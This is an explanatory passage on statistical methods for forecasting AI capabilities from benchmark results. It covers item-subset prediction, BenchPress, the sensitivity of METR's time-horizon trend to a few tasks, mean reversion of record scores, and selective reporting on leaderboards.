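The other cause is that weak models provide no information about hard items. If a benchmark has 60 ordinary items and 40 hard ones that no source model has ever solved, every source model's score depends entirely on the ordinary items. The regression gives the hard items a weight of zero, since success on them never varied. A new model that solves all the ordinary items and half of the hard ones scores 80%, but the equation can predict at most about 60%. Running more items doesn't help, because any additional hard items also get a weight of zero.

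mRMR has the same weakness. An item that no source model solves has no mutual information with the full score, so the procedure has no reason to choose it, even though it may be exactly the item that separates the new model from its predecessors. Bowyer and colleagues note that a model much stronger than the source models may pass every chosen item. They advise against using the method for such models.

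Item response theory is less vulnerable because a model's estimated ability, θ, has no upper limit, and as it rises, the predicted chance of success approaches 100% on every item. But the curves for the hardest items are poorly estimated, which may be why gp-IRT did slightly worse than a random average. Anchor points also have no built-in ceiling below 100%, because their weights add up to 1.

### The same test with better-chosen items

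In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues ran their own extrapolation test on seven benchmarks, again with 30 source models and 10% of the items. The target models were the strongest 30%, and the source models came from either the weakest 70% or the weakest half. The table gives each method's root mean squared error in percentage points, then the share of target-model pairs it ranked in the wrong order.

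| Method | Similar models | Sources from weakest 70% | Sources from weakest half | Wrong order, similar models | Wrong order, weakest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Best of 10,000 subsets with kernel ridge | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 10% | 20% |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Average of random items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
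| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The method that worked best for similar models had six times the error when the source models came from the weakest half, so better selection doesn't solve the problem. The rankings also got worse, which matters because a developer might tolerate scores that are all 11 points too low if the order were right. With mRMR, about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order, twice as many as with a random average. A strong model that solves every chosen item looks the same as an even stronger one.

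The regression methods still had errors above 8 points when the source models were the weakest 70% instead of the weakest half, even though the strongest source models were then almost as good as the weakest targets. The methods need source models throughout the targets' performance range.

The anchor-point method did only slightly worse than random sampling in Zhang and colleagues' extrapolation test, but in Bowyer and colleagues' test its error was about three times that of random sampling when the source models came from the weakest half. A likely reason for the larger error is the small number of source models. If none of 30 weak models can solve a large group of items, those items have identical records and may end up in one cluster. A single item then represents all of them, and the target model's answer to it can change the estimate by many points.

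The methods predicted scores much more accurately for models from an unfamiliar developer than for models stronger than the source models. Bowyer and colleagues also held out one model family at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, excluding all its members from the source models. On six benchmarks, the error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression was 1.9 points, the same as before. The test used only five families, and their members' abilities were within the range of the source models. The result suggests that the methods can work for a model with a new architecture or training recipe, as long as it isn't much stronger than those already measured.

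Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at what makes a target model hard to predict. They measured how similar two models are by how often they are both right or both wrong on an item, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each score 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For almost every method, errors were larger on models that were less similar to the source models, but the relation was fairly loose. For ridge regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was more negative than −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Low similarity is therefore a reason to expect larger errors, but it isn't enough to estimate the error in a particular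 prediction.

### Correcting the predictions with the target's own answers

AIPW, the one method that beat a random average in both extrapolation tests, stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. Statisticians developed it for surveys and medical studies with missing data, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a random sample of items.
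2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts whether the target gets an item right from which source models got that item right. The data for this fit are the sampled items.
3. Use the regression to predict the target's result on every item in the benchmark.
4. Combine the predictions with the real answers.

The last step uses the formula

estimate = average real result on the sample + (average prediction on all items − average prediction on the sample)

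The part in brackets estimates how much easier or harder the sample was than the whole benchmark. Suppose the target gets 80% of the sample right, and the predictions average 80% on the sample and 76% on all items. The sample was apparently 4 points too easy, so the target's estimated score on the whole benchmark is 76%.

AIPW holds up better because an error that shifts all the predictions equally cancels out. If the predictions were all 20 points too low, they would average 60% on the sample and 56% on all items, and the estimate would still be 76%. Ordinary ridge regression doesn't correct this error, since its prediction is the final answer. AIPW also fits its weights to the target model's own answers, so a strong model's success on hard items counts fully.

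The source models still determine how much the method improves on a random average. If their results don't help predict which items the target will solve, the correction is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the sample average. In the ideal case, when the sample is a small part of the benchmark and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real results, the standard error is √(1 − ρ²) times that of a random average. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the error by 29%, but 0.5 reduces it by only 13%.

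Zhang and colleagues measured reductions of about that size. With 50 items, AIPW's error was 30% lower than a random average's for similar models and 13% lower for stronger ones, and it was lower on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the extrapolation test. With 200 items, the advantage on stronger models shrank to 2%. In Bowyer and colleagues' test, AIPW's error was 3.6 points and the random average's was 3.8, with overlapping 95% intervals.

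For a model that may set a new record, the evidence favours running as large a random sample as is practical. AIPW is worth adding if other models' item-level results are already available. The regression methods are better suited to comparing versions of a model during training, where plenty of similar models exist and cutting the error from 3.5 points to 2 can save many runs. If the target's average on the random sample is higher than any source model's full score, the forecaster shouldn't trust a regression fitted to those models.

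### Predicting whole benchmarks

Forecasters often have no results for individual questions, because companies usually publish only one score per benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tests how well some of a model's published scores predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, mostly from 2024 to 2026. After they merged near-duplicate benchmarks and model settings, they had 2,604 scores, and 77% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score.

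Their method, BenchPress, fills in the gaps. It first converts percentages to logits and puts every benchmark on a common scale, on which 0 is the average of the models tested and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It then predicts

standardised score of model m on benchmark b = a_m + u_m1 × v_b1 + u_m2 × v_b2

Here a_m is the model's average over its known benchmarks. The two u's describe how the model's strengths differ from other models', and the two v's describe how much the benchmark depends on each of these strengths. The procedure fits the u's while holding the v's fixed, then fits the v's while holding the u's fixed, and repeats until the predictions match the known scores as closely as a penalty on large values allows.

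For example, suppose a model is on average 1.2 standard deviations above other models, so a_m is 1.2. On one benchmark, its first factor adds 0.15 and its second subtracts 0.42, so its predicted standardised score is 0.93. If the logits on that benchmark average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted logit is 1.13, which converts to a score of 76%.

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores. The median absolute error on the hidden scores was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average and about 8 for assuming that a model is equally far above or below average on every benchmark. BenchPress also had a lower error than a simple baseline on two independent collections of scores, though the improvement on HELM was modest, at 2.9 points compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median.

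They also compared BenchPress with GPT-5.5, which they gave the target model's known scores and the results of five similar models. GPT-5.5 had an error of 3.5 points when the models' and benchmarks' names were included. Without the names, its error was 4.7 points, almost the same as BenchPress's. This fits Shan and colleagues' finding that a language model's advantage comes largely from prior information about the systems.

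### How strong is the evidence for two factors?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude from two kinds of evidence that two numbers per model largely determine its scores on all benchmarks. Mathematically, the table of scores is approximately rank 2.

The more convincing test predicts hidden scores using different numbers of factors. Using too few misses real differences between models and using too many fits noise; the error was lowest with two. To make sure the method wasn't copying scores from models closely related to the target, the researchers removed the newest 17 models from the training data and predicted each one separately from two-thirds of its own scores. Two factors were again best in logits, but in raw percentages, one, two and three factors performed too similarly to separate.

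The other test uses parts of the table with no missing scores, where one can calculate directly how much of the variation each factor explains. The first factor alone explained 78% to 90% of the variation, and two factors together explained 91% to 98%. But these complete blocks are small, so two factors had little variety to explain. The block with 13 benchmarks contains only 6 models, and the one with 42 models contains only 4 benchmarks.

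The first factor is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second factor separates coding and long-document tests from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models that score highest on it are Claude models, so it resembles the "Claudiness" that Greg Burnham found in Epoch AI's data. It may also partly reflect release dates, because some of the mathematics tests at one end date from 2026, while many of the models at the other end date from 2024 and early 2025.

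These data therefore support using two factors, but models may have more than two abilities. Adding a factor for a real third ability could still make predictions worse if there are too few scores to estimate it. BenchPress uses each model's average as well as the two factors, so it describes each model with three numbers.

### Five benchmarks instead of 133

If a few numbers describe a model, a few well-chosen benchmarks should be enough to estimate them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built up a set of "probe" benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced the median error over the whole table. The first five were:

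- GPQA Diamond
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields
- a rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces
- MMLU-Pro
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles

The median error was 3.93 points when these five scores were known. It was 4.55 points with a cheaper set, which replaces three of the probes with a code-editing test, MATH-500 and AIME 2026.

Both figures understate the error to expect when the method predicts a missing score. The researchers chose the probes using the same table on which they measured the error, and they describe the sets as specific to that snapshot of the data. They also counted the probe scores as predictions with zero error. The average model in the table has 31 known scores. If five of them are probes, the median error over all 31 is about the 40th percentile of the errors on the other 26, so more than half of the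 actual predictions miss by more than the reported figure.

Counting known scores as perfect also favours popular benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a useful probe partly because most developers report it. A random set of five benchmarks did much worse, but 77% of the table is empty, so such a set supplies only about one known score per model. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the chosen benchmarks' content from the benefit of having more scores.

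Individual predictions are much less certain than the median error suggests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's intervals, meant to contain the real score 90% of the time, were about 27 points wide. A forecaster can do better by keeping only the most reliable predictions. They trained a small model to estimate the risk of error in each prediction, based on how much different methods disagreed and how much relevant data the table contained. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk.

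The filled-in scores are good enough for many comparisons. They put 84% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose real scores differed by at least 5 points. But BenchPress works from scores that different companies published using different prompts, tools and computing budgets, so it predicts what a company would probably publish, which may differ from what an independent tester would measure.

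### Why new models were easier to predict this time

The most relevant test for forecasting covers 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each model, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on models released earlier. They then gave BenchPress a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score given, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

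The last of these figures is misleading because revealed scores again count as zero error. When ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores in the table are revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 errors on the unrevealed scores, and the reported error is 0.5 points. Revealing only five scores causes less distortion, but the errors on the unrevealed scores are still somewhat larger than 4.8 points.

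Even so, BenchPress did not fail in the way that regression on items did. Several differences explain why the two results are compatible.

Most importantly, a newer model isn't necessarily a stronger one. The 27 targets include GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and other small models that were weaker than many earlier releases. Most of the other targets were close in strength to some of the training models. In the item-level tests, by contrast, every target was stronger than every source model, and the experimenters deliberately removed the models in between.

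BenchPress also starts with less noisy information, because each known benchmark score usually summarises the answers to hundreds of items and so depends less on luck than a single answer does. And it adds a model's average lead to each prediction in full, whereas ridge regression on items would shrink that lead. If a new model is two standard deviations above average on its known benchmarks, the prediction for every other benchmark starts at two standard deviations above average, before the two factors adjust it.

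For GPT-5, the median error fell from 14.0 points with one score revealed, among the largest of the 27, to 4.7 points with five. Five of GPT-5's own scores were largely enough to show how good it was, which the earlier models' scores could not do. AIPW works better than ordinary regression for the same reason.

Finally, the two literatures have different standards of success. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, averaging 50 random items gave a mean error of 4.6 to 4.8 points, or a median error of about 4 if the errors are normally distributed. With five known benchmark scores, BenchPress therefore predicts another benchmark slightly less accurately than running 50 of its items would. That accuracy is useful to a forecaster who can't run the model, but BenchPress would count as a failure among item-level methods because it doesn't beat the simplest baseline, averaging random items.

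BenchPress depends on similar models too. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models whose scores most resembled the target's, its errors rose. They also predicted scores for the newest third of the models, and the predictions were worse when based on the oldest third than on the middle third. They accept that BenchPress isn't designed to predict a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone, and suggest that Ruan and colleagues' scaling approach is better suited to this.

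## How can a handful of tasks determine a long-run trend?

Researchers sometimes choose a small subset of items to save the cost of a full run, but a few tasks can also determine a result without anyone choosing them, because they lie where data are scarce. The leverage of a data point is how far an estimate moves when that point changes. Every item in a plain average over 100 items has the same leverage, since one more right answer adds one percentage point, but some points in a fitted curve or trend line have far more leverage than others.

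METR's time horizon is the best-studied example. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks: 97 software tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours from the HCAST collection, 7 research tasks of 8 hours each from RE-Bench, and 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds. The team wrote the shortest tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2.

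METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted an S-curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a horizon of 1 hour and a β of 0.6, the chance is 77% on 15-minute tasks, 35% on 2-hour tasks and 14% on 8-hour tasks. It reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, or a fifth of the horizon, a ratio typical of the models in the paper.

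The last step is to plot the logarithm of the record-setting models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240).

### How much does one task matter?

Suppose β is fixed and every task counts equally. The best-fitting horizon is then the one at which the curve predicts as many successes as the model actually had. If the suite has d tasks in every doubling of length, moving the whole curve one doubling to the right adds d predicted successes. One more solved task therefore moves the curve by 1/d of a doubling:

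new horizon = old horizon × 2^(1/d)

Fourteen tasks that take between 1 and 4 hours cover two doublings, so there are 7 tasks per doubling (d = 7), and solving one more task raises the horizon by about 10%. With only one task per doubling, solving one more would double the horizon.

The same reasoning gives the random error. If success on each task is independent of the others, the number solved has a standard deviation of about √(d/β), so the standard error of the horizon is about 1/√(dβ) doublings. For a d of 7 and a β of 0.6, that is half a doubling, and the 95% interval extends by a factor of 1.9 in each direction. This is close to the factor of about 2 each way that one of the paper's main authors at METR gives as the usual error in a note on the method's limitations.

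Running each task many times hardly reduces this error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on a later suite of 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Because a model can usually either do a task or not, eight attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

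Leverage is less even in METR's actual calculation than under the rule, because METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A task that is alone in its family counts four times as much as a task from a family of 16.

METR also fits a separate β for each model, which lets tasks far from the horizon strongly affect the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing the data so that the model solved every task under 15 minutes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's results.

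This happens because the S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Using one β for all models reduces the problem, and in METR's tests this version also best predicted results on held-out task families. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

### The 14 tasks that mattered in 2025

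In December 2025, a critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the record horizon had been between about 1 and 4 hours throughout the year, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, and most of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizon by training them on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

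The critic's best example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved about 60% of the tasks that were between 1 and 2 hours long, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks between 2 and 4 hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. By the rule above, solving two of those six would have raised the horizon to about 72 minutes, a gain equal to two months of progress at the rate METR had reported.

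METR accepts much of this in its note on limitations, and advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, a difference of one or two tasks. But luck on one or two tasks can't explain the whole rise in 2025, since going from 1 hour to 4 hours takes about 14 more solved tasks. A reader quoted in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 gained mainly on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. That weakens the suspicion about the six cybersecurity-heavy tasks, though long tasks were scarce too.

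The critic also calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy and a fixed β, ignoring which tasks it had solved, and got much the same trend. This follows from the derivation above, since with a fixed β and equal weights, the horizon depends only on how many tasks a model solves. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability on the suite, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. The human times are therefore useful mainly for converting accuracy into hours.

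The critic concluded from this that the exponential trend was almost built into the method, but that doesn't follow because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in fitting the S-curves. If models had gained fewer tasks each year, the same method would have shown growth slowing down. A METR employee replied that many other curves also give an exponential trend.

The critic also doubted whether human time predicts success at all without the very short tasks. In the original paper, human time explained 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. A reader who repeated the calculation without the collection of shortest tasks got almost the same slope, but human time explained only 51% of the variation. It is still a useful predictor for longer tasks, though a much rougher one.

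Nguyen and Fithian used a model that lets task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

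### The longer trend and other kinds of task

The 14 tasks matter much less for the trend since 2019. Horizons rose from 2 seconds to 110 minutes over that period, which is 11.7 doublings. An error of a factor of 2 in o3's horizon would add or remove one doubling, changing the growth rate by 9%. The same error would change the rate by half if the trend covered only the rise from 1 hour to 4, which is two doublings. The scarcity of tasks is therefore a serious problem for judging whether progress sped up in 2025, but a minor one for judging whether horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

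METR has also found exponential growth in other fields. Horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench Verified annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would make older models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

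These replications support the general pattern of exponential growth better than they support any particular doubling time. Video understanding is one exception. Nguyen and Fithian note that on METR's video tasks, how long a task took humans was only weakly related to whether models succeeded, and METR questioned whether a time horizon made sense there.

### When a model nears the end of the suite

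The problem is worst for the strongest models, because they fail few of the tasks in a suite. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve each time.

The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.7 times the lower limit. Some of the random samples leave out several of the long tasks that the model failed, and then very little stops the fitted curve from extending far to the right. METR's note leaves open whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

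Opus 4.6 was even closer to the end of the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often had to guess how long the longest tasks take humans, which makes the newest models' horizons noisier. Opus 4.6's horizon also depended heavily on a few tasks of one kind. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks then in the suite. Without the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

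METR traced the drop mainly to four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimisation, which these tasks involve. Even so, the model's horizon would have been about 40% shorter on a suite with fewer such tasks, a difference equal to roughly three months of progress.

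Small choices in the fitting also have more effect here. Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a mild penalty on steep curves. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less. For Opus 4.6, METR's other reasonable choices of curve gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. These differences are still well within the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

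### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026, METR released a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper limit of its interval fell from over 20 hours to about 12.

The revision also shows how far a trend can move when only the tests change. The table gives the doubling time of the horizon in days:

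| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The trend since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 21-fold at the old rate and about 48-fold at the new one.

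Most of the difference came from the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR believes the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also changed its testing software, but when it ran three models on the new suite with both systems, the horizons were almost the same. METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33 models, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same models.

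### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because many errors affect all models together. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI models given their human times, every horizon is too long. Suppose all horizons are too long by the same factor c. Then

log₂ (measured horizon) = log₂ (true horizon) + log₂ c

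The extra term moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time is still correct.

An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does change the date at which models are forecast to reach a given horizon. If all measured horizons were ten times too long, the forecast date would be 3.3 doublings too early, which is nearly two years at a doubling time of seven months and one year at 3.6 months.

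Errors cancel in this way only between models whose horizons depend on mostly the same tasks. The horizons of an early version of GPT-4 (a few minutes) and Opus 4.5 (about five hours) depend on largely different tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper by lowering its early part and raising its late part.

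Errors in task length can especially distort the trend when they vary with the length of the task. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least 8 hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In its analysis, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length. Suppose 1-hour tasks are labeled correctly, but tasks labeled as 8 hours really take 4. Models that progressed from 1-hour tasks to 4-hour tasks would appear to have reached 8-hour tasks, which is three doublings instead of two. A true doubling time of six months would then appear to be four months.

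METR's note on limitations raises this possibility for 2025 and credits the point to Tom Cunningham, its author's colleague. ErnestScribbler identified a related risk. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed the doubling time. But if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished faster than others, making the long tasks look too short and the measured doubling time longer than the true one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

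Individual models can also shift the trend, especially the first and last. If seven record-setting models are released two months apart and their horizons double every four months, overestimating the last model's horizon by a factor of 2 gives a fitted doubling time of 3.3 months, and underestimating it by the same factor gives 5.1 months. The same error in the middle model wouldn't change the slope at all. Errors in the newest model's horizon are therefore among the most damaging to the trend, and that horizon is usually poorly measured when it approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks.

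Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and put little confidence in the faster trend among them. The faster trend held for later models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated from Time Horizon 1.1 that horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing budgets.

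### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, the suite had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so very few of them could show where such a model's success rate fell below 50%.

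That is why Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks to estimate the November horizons of up to 27 hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the two recent trends in Time Horizon 1.1. The expected slowdown has not appeared so far.

It is safer to calculate growth from models that METR has run on the same tasks than to join the new horizons to the old ones. The previous change of tasks moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which equals more than two months of progress at the new doubling time. The older suite is best used only to check whether the growth rate is similar.

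The horizons also cover only tasks with results that a computer or a fixed rule can check. METR also tested models on more open-ended work, and the results were much weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

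Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with human time for tasks longer than those in the old suite. If 30-hour and 100-hour tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI models, as 2-minute and 30-minute tasks nearly are, a small improvement in ability could more than triple the horizon. They recommend publishing a graph of each task's difficulty for AI models against its human time, which would show any range where difficulty levels off.

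## When should an unusually high score be expected to fall back?

The newest record often has the most leverage on a trend, so a forecaster needs to know how much of it is luck. A measured score is the model's true score (what it would get on the whole pool of similar items) plus an error that depends on the particular items and runs. Among many models, those at the top are likely to have had lucky errors. When they are measured again, the new errors average zero, so the top scores tend to fall, an effect statisticians call mean reversion.

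### How far a score should fall

Suppose the true scores in a group of models have variance T (the square of their standard deviation) and measurement adds unrelated errors with variance E. The measured scores then have variance T + E. The share of this variance that comes from real differences between models is the reliability:

reliability = T / (T + E)

The best straight-line prediction of the true score from the measured one has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the measured scores. The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so the covariance is just T, and the slope is the reliability:

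expected true score = mean + reliability × (measured score − mean)

Suppose a group of models has a mean score of 70% and a true standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the variance of true scores, T, is 16. One model scores 80%. For a typical model in the group, the error variance, E, is the square of the standard error, which is √(0.7 × 0.3/n) converted to percentage points, where n is the number of questions.

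| Test length | Standard error | Reliability | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items | 2.0 points | 0.79 | 78% |
| 30 items | 8.4 points | 0.19 | 72% |

A score of 80% is therefore good evidence of a strong model on the long test but weak evidence on the short one. The expected true scores are only averages, however. On the 30-item test, the true score has a standard deviation of 3.6 points around 72%, so the model could well be among the best in the group.

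Nobody observes the true variance directly, but a forecaster can estimate it by subtracting E from the variance of the measured scores. This estimate is imprecise for small groups of models. In the 30-item example, the measured variance is 86 and E is 70, which gives an estimate of 16. With only 20 models, the standard error of the measured variance is about 28, so the true variance could easily be close to zero or three times the estimate.

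The formula also assumes that true scores are roughly normally distributed. If a new training method occasionally produces a much better model, a score far above the rest is more likely to be real than the formula implies. The formula corrects only for luck, not for the advantage of having trained on the test items, which raises a model's score every time it takes the test.

### What a new record should fall back towards

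A new frontier model's unusually high score should be expected to fall back towards the score that the trend predicts for its release date. Using the average of older models instead would treat ordinary progress as luck. The same mistake makes item-level regressions pull strong models towards weaker ones.

Suppose the trend predicts 79% on the 500-item test, and true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points around the trend. A measured 80% then implies an expected true score of 79.5%. If the trend instead predicts 82%, the same measurement implies an expected true score of about 81%. In that case, even if 80% is a record, it is probably low by chance, and a forecaster should expect it to rise.

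### New runs and new items

How far a score falls also depends on what the second measurement changes. If a model solves item i with probability p_i, the error variance has two parts:

E = (average of p_i(1 − p_i))/n + (variance of p_i)/n

The first part is luck from run to run, and the second is luck in which items the test contains. For example, models that always solve 60% of the pool, never solve 20%, and solve the remaining 20% half the time have a true score of 70%. On a 30-item test, the standard deviation is 4.1 points from run-to-run luck and 7.3 points from the selection of items.

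If one of these models scores 80%, and the group's true scores vary as before, its expected score is 78% on a rerun of the same 30 items but 72% on 30 new ones. Someone forecasting the published score should therefore expect little reversion as long as the items stay the same. Real models may be even more consistent from run to run, as Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's tasks.

The example exaggerates how much of a model's lead over other models is luck, because the same items tend to be easy for different models. An easy set of items raises the whole group's scores, and therefore the mean. METR (2026) notes that, for this reason, error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for individual time horizons.

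### The best of many attempts

Records also come from a selection process, since people compare many scores and report the highest. If k equally good entries have independent, normally distributed errors, the best one exceeds its true score by the following amounts on average:

| Entries | Excess, in standard errors | Excess on a 500-item test, true score 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 points |
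| 5 | 1.2 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.8 points |

The reversion formula already covers this case. When entries are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, so the reliability is zero and the best estimate of the winner's true score is the average score of all the entries. An outsider who sees only the winning score can't calculate that average.

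Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, calculated how much chance inflates the record on a shared test. If 1,000 programs all have a true accuracy of 90% and are scored on the same 3,000 items, the best score averages 91.7%. It averages 92.9% on 1,000 items and 91.0% on 10,000. An inflated record can also hide real progress. On the 3,000-item test, a new program with a true accuracy of 91.05% is significantly better than the other 1,000 by the usual standard, but has only about a 10% chance of beating the average record of 91.7%.

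Real competitors differ in accuracy and their scores are correlated, and both facts reduce the bias. When the true accuracies in the simulation ranged evenly from 87.5% to 90%, the record was 1.3 points too high instead of 1.7. When the programs also tended to make the same mistakes, it was 1.0 point too high.

On tests of similar length, a top score is more believable when it is far ahead of the other scores than when many are close behind it. Two contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, illustrate this. In a contest to predict obesity risk, 3,498 teams competed and the best score was 91.16%. Møllersen and Holsbø estimated that the best true accuracy was about 90.62%, which roughly a third of the teams had exceeded on the test. In a contest to identify diseases in cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%, on about 15,000 images. Their method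 left that winner's score unchanged.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection is harder to correct for when the losing scores are secret. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Chatbot Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4.

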